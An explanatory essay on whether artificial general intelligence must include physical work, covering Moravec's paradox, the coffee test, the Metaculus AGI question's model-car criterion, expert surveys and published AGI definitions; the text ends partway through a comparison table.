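# Does artificial general intelligence require physical work? Robotics, embodiment and economically meaningful labour

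## What it means to say that AGI needs a body

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a very wide range of tasks. Researchers have never agreed on which tasks belong in that range, and their largest disagreement is over whether an AI must do physical work, such as cooking, building and cleaning, or only the work people do at a desk. Suppose a company builds an AI that does every remote job well, where a remote job is one whose results a worker can deliver entirely through a computer. The system writes software, audits accounts, drafts contracts and teaches Greek over video. It can also explain in detail how to load a dishwasher, but when engineers connect it to a robot to do the job, it breaks the glasses. Whether this system counts as AGI depends on whether the definition includes physical work.

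No system exists in quite this form, and some real robots handle dishes better than the imagined one. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a household humanoid, the SeeLight S1, that cleared a table and loaded a dishwasher in a model apartment in Wuhan. The imagined system is useful because two people can agree on everything it can and cannot do and still give different answers.

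Physical work is work in which someone or something must move, handle or inspect objects on site. A machine that does it needs actuators, such as motors and grippers, which turn control signals into movement. Embodiment is broader and means having a body through which a system senses and acts, even if that body exists only in a simulation. A simulated humanoid is therefore embodied but does no physical work. The labour market also doesn't divide neatly into remote and physical work. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, pointed out that teachers and pharmacists generally work in person, although their jobs demand far less dexterity than those of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

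### Three separate claims

Someone who says AGI needs a body may mean one of three things. The definitional claim is that the word AGI should cover physical work, so the imagined system does not count as AGI, however well it reasons. The developmental claim is that a mind cannot become general without sensing and acting, so nobody could have built the imagined system without giving it a body, at least during training. The economic claim is that AI cannot transform the economy without doing physical work, so the imagined system might make its owners very rich and still leave most of the world's work largely unchanged.

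The usual definition of "transform" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, complained that most readers took the term to mean something much smaller. To show the scale intended, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, in which the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war. An AI that added a couple of percentage points to annual growth for a decade would be a huge commercial success, but it would not refute the economic claim because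 it would fall short of this definition.

Karnofsky defines transformative AI only by its effects, so it need not have any particular set of human abilities. He allowed that an AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up science enough to qualify while lacking much of what people can do, so transformative AI could arrive without AGI. His more detailed version gives three ways to qualify, which depend on physical work to different degrees. The first is AI able to do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or behind more than half of all wages, at roughly human cost. A system confined to a computer would struggle to meet at least the jobs threshold. The second is AI that can fill every necessary function of human scientists, unaided, in developing some technology that then drives the transition. This can also involve physical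 work, since a chemist's functions include working at a lab bench. The third is technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, if it became powerful enough to drive such a transition itself.

Each of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. For example, suppose everyone agrees on a definition of AGI that includes washing dishes. Engineers train a system on text and pictures, without giving it a body, and it learns to reason as broadly as any person. Human technicians carry out its experiments, which yield a very cheap source of energy and lead to a new industrial revolution. The definitional claim would be true, because the system still would not count as AGI if it couldn't wash dishes. The other two claims would be false, because the system learned to reason without a body and the economy was transformed without robots.

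Now suppose that only the developmental claim is true. After finding that nothing else works, a laboratory raises a neural network in a simulated house for the equivalent of ten years. It then deletes the house, copies the finished network onto thousands of servers and sets the copies to research and office work. If AGI means mastery of cognitive tasks, the copies are AGI even though they have no bodies, because the network needed a body only during training. Their discoveries may transform the economy, with people doing the building.

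The economic claim can also be true on its own. Even if a system trained on text could reason about everything and everyone called it AGI, people would still want houses, meals and someone to lift them out of bed in hospital. Work that AI couldn't do would become a bottleneck, meaning that it would limit total output however cheap everything else became. Software and legal advice could cost almost nothing while growth stayed ordinary.

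The developmental claim has content only if "general" refers to the breadth of what a system can learn and reason about. If "general" also includes physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher, then a system without actuators fails to be general by definition, and we learn nothing about minds. An argument for the developmental claim that relies on this broader meaning has assumed the definitional claim.

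Different evidence also bears on each of the three claims. No experiment can refute a definition, which can be judged only on whether it is clear, fits the way people use the word, and picks out something worth tracking. A single system that became general without a body would refute the developmental claim. The economic claim depends on how much of the economy's output relies on physical tasks and how easily producers can substitute other things for them.

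### Prerequisite, component or consequence

A second distinction is when capable robots arrive relative to AGI. They might be a prerequisite, which must come first. They might be a component, so that nothing counts as AGI until it includes them. Or they might be a consequence, if AGI arrives on computers and then makes good robots possible.

The difference matters most for forecasting when AGI will arrive. Here, C is the year in which AI can do all remote work, and P is the year in which machines can do physical work about as well as people. If robots are a component of AGI, it arrives in the later of the two years, max(C, P). If they are a prerequisite, P cannot come after C, and progress in laundry robots could give early warning of AGI. If they are a consequence, P equals C plus some lag, and the clumsiness of today's robots is very weak evidence about how near AGI is, because robots would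 stay clumsy until shortly after it arrived.

The developmental claim is the natural reason to call robots a prerequisite for AGI, but it supports only a weak version of that view, because a simulated body might be enough for training. The definitional claim makes robots a component of AGI. They could also be a consequence of earlier AI, because an AI that has mastered remote work could design the robots needed to meet the definition. It would do the work of robotics engineers, designing grippers, writing simulators and working out why the last trial failed. It would still have to wait for factories to make parts and for robots to run trials in real time.

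The length of that lag also determines how much the economic claim matters. Even if AI cannot transform the economy through remote work alone, that limit hardly matters if remote AI can produce competent robots within two years, but it matters a great deal if doing so takes thirty.

There is already a small example of general AI making a robot more capable. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected GPT Astra, a frontier model that handles images and language, to a Unitree G1 humanoid in a kitchen the system had not seen before. Without training specific to that kitchen, the robot gathered up coffee bags, threw away cartons that had gone bad and fetched medicine that was out of view at the start. This only partly supports the consequence view. The model decided where to go and what to pick up, and revised its plan when an action failed, but it relied on a library of motor skills,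 such as picking and drawer-opening, that the researchers had supplied.

### How the physical world entered the definition and left it

The disagreement is older than the term AGI. In a 1948 report, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes, the mathematician Alan Turing considered building a robot that would roam and learn for itself. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine, but dismissed it as too slow and impractical. He preferred to see what a "brain" more or less without a body could do, starting with language learning and games such as chess.

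Two years later he was less decided. At the end of his paper on machine intelligence, Turing (1950) described two routes. One begins with a very abstract activity such as chess. The other gives the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaches it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both. The second route requires eyes and ears, but Turing does not mention hands. Earlier in the paper he had remarked that a machine without legs could not go out and fill the coal scuttle, but he thought this need not worry its teachers much, since Helen Keller had been educated while deaf and blind. He thought two-way communication was what mattered. Keller's case is weaker evidence than he suggested, because she learned her first words through touch, with her teacher spelling them into her hand.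 It shows that a mind can do without two senses, but not that it can do without a body.

The language models of the 2020s at first combined parts of the two routes. They learned language, but from text, without anyone pointing to the things the words named. The symbol grounding problem is whether words learned this way connect with the things they stand for.

Computers made progress on abstract games before physical skills, and by the 1980s roboticists had noticed the pattern. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could reach adult level at draughts or intelligence tests with comparative ease, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, arose because natural selection has refined animals' ability to see and move over hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning evolved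 much more recently, and in his view it seems hard to us without being inherently so.

Erdil makes the argument more carefully. He estimates that the human genome holds around 400 megabytes of information, while recording the brain's connections would take about 100 terabytes, so evolution cannot have encoded our skills in the genome in advance. It could instead improve the brain's methods of learning and the organs that provide their input. It did this most for skills that were both old and important to survival, such as seeing and handling objects, rather than for recent skills like algebra that mattered little to survival. He says the result surprises people because we judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed the average, and almost everyone is about equally good at old skills.

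If that is right, it supports the definitional claim. Dexterity would be among the most sophisticated things a brain does, and a definition of general intelligence that excluded it as mere mechanics would leave out much of the intelligence. The paradox is less reliable as a forecasting rule. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers find neither kind interesting, and if they leave both out, the remaining tasks will seem to confirm the paradox whether or not it is true. He adds that computer vision was a standard example until deep learning overturned it around 2012, and that the same could happen with robotics.

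The robots of 2026 fit Moravec's pattern unevenly. Fung (2026), in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, noted that the robot Tiangong Ultra had run 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58, while no robot could yet reliably take a household's laundry from basket to ironing. Mobility was half of Moravec's example, and robots now have it on a running track. Cloth is harder because it changes shape whenever anyone touches it, but robots are getting better at handling it. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, reported that a machine from the French company Gobano Robotics had folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with 99.5 per cent success. It worked at 68 per cent of a human worker's throughput, so it folded about as many towels in that time as a person would in 12 hours. The machine folds only white towels and does no other work.

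Tests of general intelligence once assumed physical ability. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the field's pioneers, proposed an employment test that measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces his sample of 22 jobs, which includes programmer, paralegal and proofreader as well as roofer's helper, farm worker and dishwasher. At least eight of the 22 are plainly manual. The imagined system would get a partial score on Nilsson's scale, which is arguably more informative than a yes or no.

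The best-known physical test of AGI comes from a 2007 interview in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that nobody would ever build a robot able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Part of his reasoning, as the blog Charcoal Design quoted it at the time, was that making coffee draws on 10 or 20 years of a person's learning, and a computer would have to go through the same. Researchers drawing up a roadmap for AGI later turned the prediction into a test. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) includes the version that Ben Goertzel and colleagues published in 2012 among its candidate definitions.

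A participant's account, Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, gives a full set of rules for the coffee test. The robot starts at the front door of a householder who has agreed to the test but has no special knowledge of robots. It has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the coffee things, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The author chose coffee because hand-coding the task makes no economic sense. Anyone who only wanted coffee would build a coffee machine into the robot, so the sensible way to pass is to build something that can learn household chores in general. He offered it as a test for "embodied AGI", which leaves room for AGI without a body.

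That other kind has since become the usual meaning of AGI. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observed that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, had predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and also "grease a car", but by 2016 the Wikipedia definition that Karnofsky quoted covered only intellectual tasks.

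Mitchell's history suggests that narrowing the definition was a retreat. It probably was, but that does not make the narrower definition wrong. People sometimes drop a requirement because it is inconvenient, then find that it was measuring the wrong thing. The physical requirement may have been measuring the quality of motors and touch sensors. Formal definitions now differ on whether AGI must be able to do physical work, and many public announcements include no definition. In September 2026, after the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

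## The Metaculus question that requires a robot to build a model car

One of the most widely quoted forecasts of AGI uses a definition that includes a robotics task. In *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus when a single AI system would first meet a fixed set of criteria. The system must pass for human in a long conversation, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and control a robot well enough to build a model racing car. About 1,900 people have made a forecast, and others often quote the median as the date when AGI will arrive, without mentioning the car.

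### What the system has to do

The conversation is a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from human participants. Everyone can send text, images and audio. The test is "adversarial" because the organisers tell the judges to ask hard questions that favour people and to try hard to identify the machine.

The system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent kit, on its own, given suitable actuators and human-readable instructions. One successful demonstration is enough, as it is for the Turing test.

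For the knowledge test, the system must average at least 90 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The older wording also required at least 75 per cent in every subject, as shown in a copy of the question on a prediction market, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The March 2026 text stored in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* no longer includes that condition. For the programming test, the system must solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level problems taken from APPS, another dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues, with one attempt at each.

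One "unified" system has to do all of this. It should be able to explain an answer on the knowledge test, for instance, or name the parts of the car as it fits them. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialist programs presented as one system. Manifold's copy also lets the question be settled by a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. A company could settle it without building the car in public.

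### What current models can already do

The best models passed 90 per cent on MMLU in 2024, so they meet the knowledge criterion. They very probably meet the programming criterion too. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a May 2026 estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with 80 per cent success. The interview problems in the programming criterion are much shorter than that. As recently as 2025, a review summarised by Longterm Wiki placed GPT-4o and o3 well short on coding as well as robotics. However, developers now rarely publish scores on APPS, so there may be no official result to cite.

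The Turing test is harder to judge, because a model can fail it for reasons largely unrelated to ability. Companies train their models to say that they are AI and to refuse dangerous requests, so a judge could identify most of them by asking how to make a chemical weapon. Someone would have to build a version that poses as a person for two hours, and then organise the test.

The remaining requirement is the model car. Robots can do some assembly work, but none is known to have built the model Ferrari, or anything equivalent, from written instructions.

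### The forecast since 2020

In 2020 the median forecast date was 50 years away, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It then moved closer quickly as language models improved. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, written soon after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, reported a median of October 2031, compared with mid-2057 a year earlier. By February 2025 the median was April 2030.

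The median forecast then moved later, reaching October 2033 by the autumn of 2025. In mid-March 2026 it was September 2032, according to the copy stored by Longterm Wiki. Metaculus's latest figure, from the second half of 2026, is 8 November 2030, but that date is very uncertain, since the middle half of the combined forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

Another Metaculus question, on the first "weakly general" AI system, involves no robot. It combines an easier Turing test with a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The system has to learn the game from the screen and explore all 24 of its rooms.

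| Date of forecast | Median for general AI | Median for weakly general AI | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | mid-2057 | October 2042 | about 15 years | The Decoder |
| 2023 | October 2031 | January 2026 | about 6 years | The Decoder |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | August 2027 | about 6 years | Barnett |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | June 2028 | under 5 years | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | September 2027 | about 3 years | Metaculus |

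### How much of the delay comes from the robot

Part of the current three-year gap between the two forecasts may have nothing to do with robots, because the questions differ in all their criteria. For example, a two-hour adversarial Turing test is harder to pass than the one in the other question.

The weakly general question also has obstacles that make the gap smaller. The system must have trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, but companies rarely reveal what they train on. They also have little financial incentive to teach a frontier model to play an Atari game from 1984. In 2023 the median forecast for this question was January 2026. The question was still open after that month, although models had long since mastered school mathematics.

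Subtracting the medians also has a mathematical problem. The general question resolves only when a system meets the last of its criteria, so its date is the later of the dates for the text and robot criteria, like max(C, P) for remote and physical work. Suppose AI has an even chance of meeting the text criteria by 2030 and, independently, an even chance of meeting the robot criterion by then. The chance that it meets both by 2030 is only 25 per cent, so the median for the pair falls after 2030, even though the robot criterion is not expected to take longer than the rest.

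The separate chances do at least put limits on the joint one. Let T mean that AI meets all the text criteria by a certain date, with a probability of 90 per cent, and let R mean that it meets the robot criterion by then, with a probability of 40 per cent. T and R together can't be more likely than R alone, so the joint probability is at most 40 per cent. The lower limit comes from the 10 per cent of cases in which T fails. Even if R succeeded in every one of those cases, that would use up only 10 of its 40 points, and T and R would both succeed in the other 30. In general:

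P(T) + P(R) − 1 ≤ P(T and R) ≤ the smaller of P(T) and P(R)

0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3 ≤ P(T and R) ≤ 0.4

If T and R were independent, the joint probability would be 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 per cent. It is probably closer to 40, because AI that can guide a robot through a long set of written instructions can very likely pass written tests too. With these numbers, the joint probability depends mostly on the robot. Even if the text criteria were certain to be met, it would be 40 per cent, whereas raising the robot's chance from 40 to 70 per cent would increase it to between 60 and 70.

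The "unified" clause could push the figure below 30 per cent, because one system might pass the written tests while a different one builds the car. Members of an expert committee could also reasonably disagree about whether some combinations are one system or two, such as the humanoid that tidied a kitchen under the direction of GPT Astra using motor skills that researchers had supplied.

### Whether the model car is a test of useful work

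A robot could pass this test and still be useless to an employer. The criterion sets no limit on time, cost or the number of failed attempts. A machine that spent a month on each car and finished one in fifty would qualify, and its owner could publish a video of only the successful attempt. The task also isn't a job, since people buy such kits for the pleasure of building them.

The towel-folding machine in the French laundry does useful work, but it would fail the Metaculus criterion because it can only fold towels.

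The car is a better test of range and dexterity. To build it, a robot has to follow instructions written for people, handle small parts, and notice when a part is in the wrong way round. But under the question's wording, one car is enough to prove "general robotic capabilities", and a developer could train a robot on that same kit for a year. Wozniak's coffee test is harder to rehearse, because the robot has never seen the kitchen.

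### Too strict and too lax

80,000 Hours considers the criteria too strict because robotics is lagging, so AI might do remote jobs or help with scientific research before it could build the car. It also considers them too lax because they don't test whether a system can pursue a goal over a long period or have a new scientific idea. A system could meet every criterion and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

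The second complaint is hard to answer, but the first depends on what AGI should mean. People who want the term to track the automation of research will see the model car as a distraction. Those who accept the definitional claim will want a harder robot test, with more tasks and a cost limit.

Defenders of the question reply that the criteria should be judged together, because conversation, programming and building a model car have so little in common that a single system able to do them all could presumably do much else. Critics answer that a developer could train a single neural network on exactly these tasks, and the result would be unified but not general. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises a similar worry about an AI model that cannot develop new abilities. Traders there put the chance that the question is too weak at 76 per cent, though they had staked very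 little, and the market's creator will settle it by personal judgement.

Forecasters also disagree about whether people who answer the question apply its criteria or their own idea of AGI. Some point out that experienced Metaculus users habitually check how a question's wording differs from its intent. Even forecasters who use the same precise criteria have disagreed. 80,000 Hours compares two groups of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting current events, who used this definition. In 2022 a group of 33 gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by the late 2040s. In 2023 a group called Samotsvety, which had studied AI much more closely, gave it about a 28 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which accounts for some of the difference.

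### Surveys about every task and every occupation

Another way to forecast AGI is to ask about everything people do for a living, which avoids choosing a task like building the model Ferrari. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put such questions to 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The respondents, about 15 per cent of those invited, had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

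In the survey, 1,714 respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A different question, put to 774 respondents, was about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions include cost, which the Metaculus criteria leave out. The instructions for both questions were to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Neither definition mentions physical work, but both cover it, including the work of an electrician.

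Grace and colleagues had run very similar surveys before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first, which drew replies from 352 researchers, 21 per cent of those contacted. The dates below are the years they give for the combined forecast reaching 50 per cent.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
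| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

These dates come from asking each person for three pairs of years and probabilities, fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. The form of the question also matters a good deal. In 2023, respondents asked for the year in which machines would have a given chance of doing every task put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked for the probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

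A gap of about 70 years between the forecasts for tasks and occupations seems to make little sense. An electrician's job consists of tasks, and if machines can do each of them better and more cheaply, it is hard to see why electricians would still be employed until 2116. In their 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggested that respondents might have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical manipulation. If so, the gap would measure how far AI researchers expect robots to lag behind.

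The other answers in the survey do not fit that explanation well. When asked which existing occupation would be among the last that machines could take over, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). Some healthcare jobs are physical, but management and the arts came next, and construction was not in the top five. Respondents also expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 22. AI has since proved such theorems, but wiring a house still requires an electrician. The journal version of the paper leaves out the suggestion about physical manipulation.

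The order of the questions may have had a larger effect. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about these jobs may have brought specific obstacles to mind. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some may also have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes that mistake when it describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording explicitly excludes.

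The same review still treats the 2023 survey as the latest large one. Katja Grace, who leads the project, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that she had run another round in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon". The 2023 forecasts are therefore old, and their dates were probably too late even when the survey was done. In 2022, researchers expected that AI would not be able to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it was doing so by 2024 at the latest.

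Forecasts also depend heavily on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, many of them early in AI careers, who considered the same "every task" definition. Half expected machines to meet it by 2030, 17 years earlier than the date Grace's respondents gave.

Leaving out physical work doesn't guarantee an early date either. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AGI that does only non-physical work. A commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and expected this in 2050 if it happened.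 That is about 20 years later than the latest Metaculus median for a system that also has to build the model Ferrari. The choice of forecasters and the standard set for non-physical work can evidently change the date by more than the robot requirement does.

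## Definitions of AGI from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Center for AI Safety

The imagined system that does every remote job but breaks the glasses is AGI by some published definitions and not by others. OpenAI defined AGI by the work a system can do, while Google DeepMind and a group led by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, defined it by mental abilities. None of the three definitions clearly requires a robot. OpenAI didn't mention physical work, and the other two groups left it out deliberately and explained why.

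### Definitions based on work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Read literally, this includes physical work such as plumbing, which is economically valuable. However, a system has to outperform people at only "most" of this work, and OpenAI did not specify how to measure that. Suppose, for illustration, that remote jobs account for 40 per cent of the hours people work but 55 per cent of their wages. A system that outperformed people at all remote jobs but no others would then be AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to hours.

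In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on how to define AGI, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) conceded that OpenAI's charter might imply robotics, but doubted that OpenAI meant this because the company had closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence, since OpenAI was still working on robots when it wrote the charter, and a company can drop a line of research without changing its mind about what AGI must do. The paper's other objections are better. Some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as emotional understanding, may have no clear price, and a system could be capable of valuable work that the law or its owners never let it do.

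OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives a second definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. The imagined system would presumably qualify, since people don't usually judge how smart someone is by their physical dexterity.

The term AGI first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud, who was worried about arms races, defined AGI as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are usable in essentially "any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. His examples include running a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. He wrote about replacing human intelligence rather than manual labour, and a machine might well run a mine from a control room. But a fitter repairing a jammed conveyor uses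 intelligence throughout the job, and a machine that can only work from the control room can't replace the fitter, so it probably fails Gubrud's definition.

Nils Nilsson's employment test is easier to apply because he gave examples of the jobs he meant. Foresight Institute reproduces his sample of 22, of which eight are manual. Another eight could probably be done entirely on a computer: meeting planner, financial examiner, programmer, sales engineer, paralegal, proofreader, geographer and family counsellor. The remaining six, such as receptionist, security guard and tour guide, need someone on site but little dexterity. The imagined system would therefore score 8 out of 22, or 36 per cent. If customers accepted a screen in place of a person, it might reach 14 out of 22, or 64 per cent.

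Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that his test was far too difficult, and answered that human-level AI must do these jobs because humans do them. MIRI points out that he relaxed the test in one respect, by requiring only that machines be able to automate a job, whether or not anyone lets them. He did so partly because many of today's jobs will disappear, as buggy-whip making did. MIRI suggests a vocational exam for each job, including the driving test for a commercial licence, and admits that this is a bit unfair, since probably no single person could pass them all. Nilsson's test compares a machine with the whole workforce, which is a much higher standard than comparing it with one worker.

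A recent work-based test leaves out physical jobs. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes giving either an AI or a skilled professional a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom. A judge then designs several days of work, which might begin with training as a call-centre operator and go on to taking real calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as the professional. Neither knows the task in advance, so a developer can't train a system specifically for it, whereas one could be trained for the model car in the Metaculus question. Ng compares the set-up to working remotely without a webcam. The imagined system would pass easily. Ng believes the test matches what the public means by AGI, but he cites no survey.

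### Definitions based on the mind

Morris and colleagues proposed a scale, "Levels of AGI", to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI. It rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do that well). Above level 1, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English.

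| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator | people doing small tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
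| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold | none |

To be rated general, a system must reach the standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues thought that "Competent AGI" was closest to what most people had meant by AGI, but that the definition in OpenAI's charter fitted level 4 better. A system could therefore meet Google DeepMind's definition of AGI well before it met OpenAI's, even if both companies ignored physical work.

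Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" leaves physical tasks out of its definition because most of the definitions it reviews do so and because robotics seems to lag behind other AI. It accepts that physical ability makes a system more general, but does not treat it as a prerequisite for AGI. It also accepts that a system might need a body to acquire some knowledge of the world, which would make embodiment critical to some paths to AGI. This is consistent with leaving physical tasks out of the definition, because the paper judges a system by what it can do and not by how it does it.

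The lag in robotics is a poor reason to exclude physical tasks, though. If machines are bad at something people do well, that normally counts against the claim that machines match people. The exclusion also has odd results. Morris and colleagues would give a fully self-driving car a high rating as narrow AI (level 4 or 5), yet the ability to drive could not raise a general system's rating. A machine could also reach the top of the scale, "artificial superintelligence", without being able to tie a shoelace.

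There is also no official test for a level. Morris and colleagues described what a good benchmark would contain but did not build one, and they declined to specify what share of tasks a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores definitions by whether they could settle a dispute, therefore gives the scale only partial credit for testability.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual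 processing, auditory processing and speed. Each contributes up to 10 per cent of an "AGI score", and 100 per cent means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 per cent and still be unable to store long-term memories.

"A Definition of AGI" leaves out motor skill and touch so that its tests measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". It defines AGI as human-level AI, with the abilities of one educated adult, as distinct from "economy-level AI", which would have the combined expertise of everyone in the workforce. Physical tasks do count in its definition of "Replacement AI", a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. One co-author, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, had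 proposed five tests for AGI in 2022, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

If AGI is defined by cognitive ability rather than economic value, a system could qualify and still be economically useless because it cost too much to run, as *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) points out. That paper also puts sensorimotor skill outside its scope, whereas *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey of the field, lists sensorimotor control among the problems that a practical AGI would have to solve.

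Google DeepMind has partly changed course. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Morris co-wrote, divides intelligence into ten faculties that partly overlap with those of Hendrycks. One is "generation", the ability to produce outputs, including text, speech, computer commands and motor control of "a body or robotic actuators". Burnell and colleagues hold that a system which falls behind people in any of the ten faculties lacks the generality of human intelligence. But motor control is only a small part of one faculty, and they have not settled how to combine the scores within it. A system that writes and speaks very well might therefore beat the median person at generation even if it couldn't move an arm. The paper also quotes Gubrud's definition, but without the words "industrial or military".

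### One system under every definition

Google co-founder Sergey Brin used two definitions of AGI in a single answer at AGI House in Silicon Valley in June 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond It* quotes the answer at length. Asked whether world models, which predict what will happen next in a scene, would help to reach AGI, Brin said that he personally thinks of AGI as AI that can improve itself, and added that he was busy with self-improvement. Other people, who he thought were "probably" more correct, take it to mean AI that can do anything a person can do. For that, he said, a system absolutely needs to understand and interact with the physical world. His answer was more qualified than the headline of Liang's article, *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language*, because he called the physical world essential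 only under the definition he doesn't use himself.

The table applies all these definitions to the imagined system, assuming it can do every remote job at least as well as a typical professional but cannot do any physical job.

| Definition | Is the imagined system AGI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | Unclear | It depends on how much valuable work is remote, and on how one measures "most" |
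| OpenAI, "generally smarter" | Yes | The definition does not mention work |
| Gubrud | Probably not | Mines and armies need intelligence on the spot |
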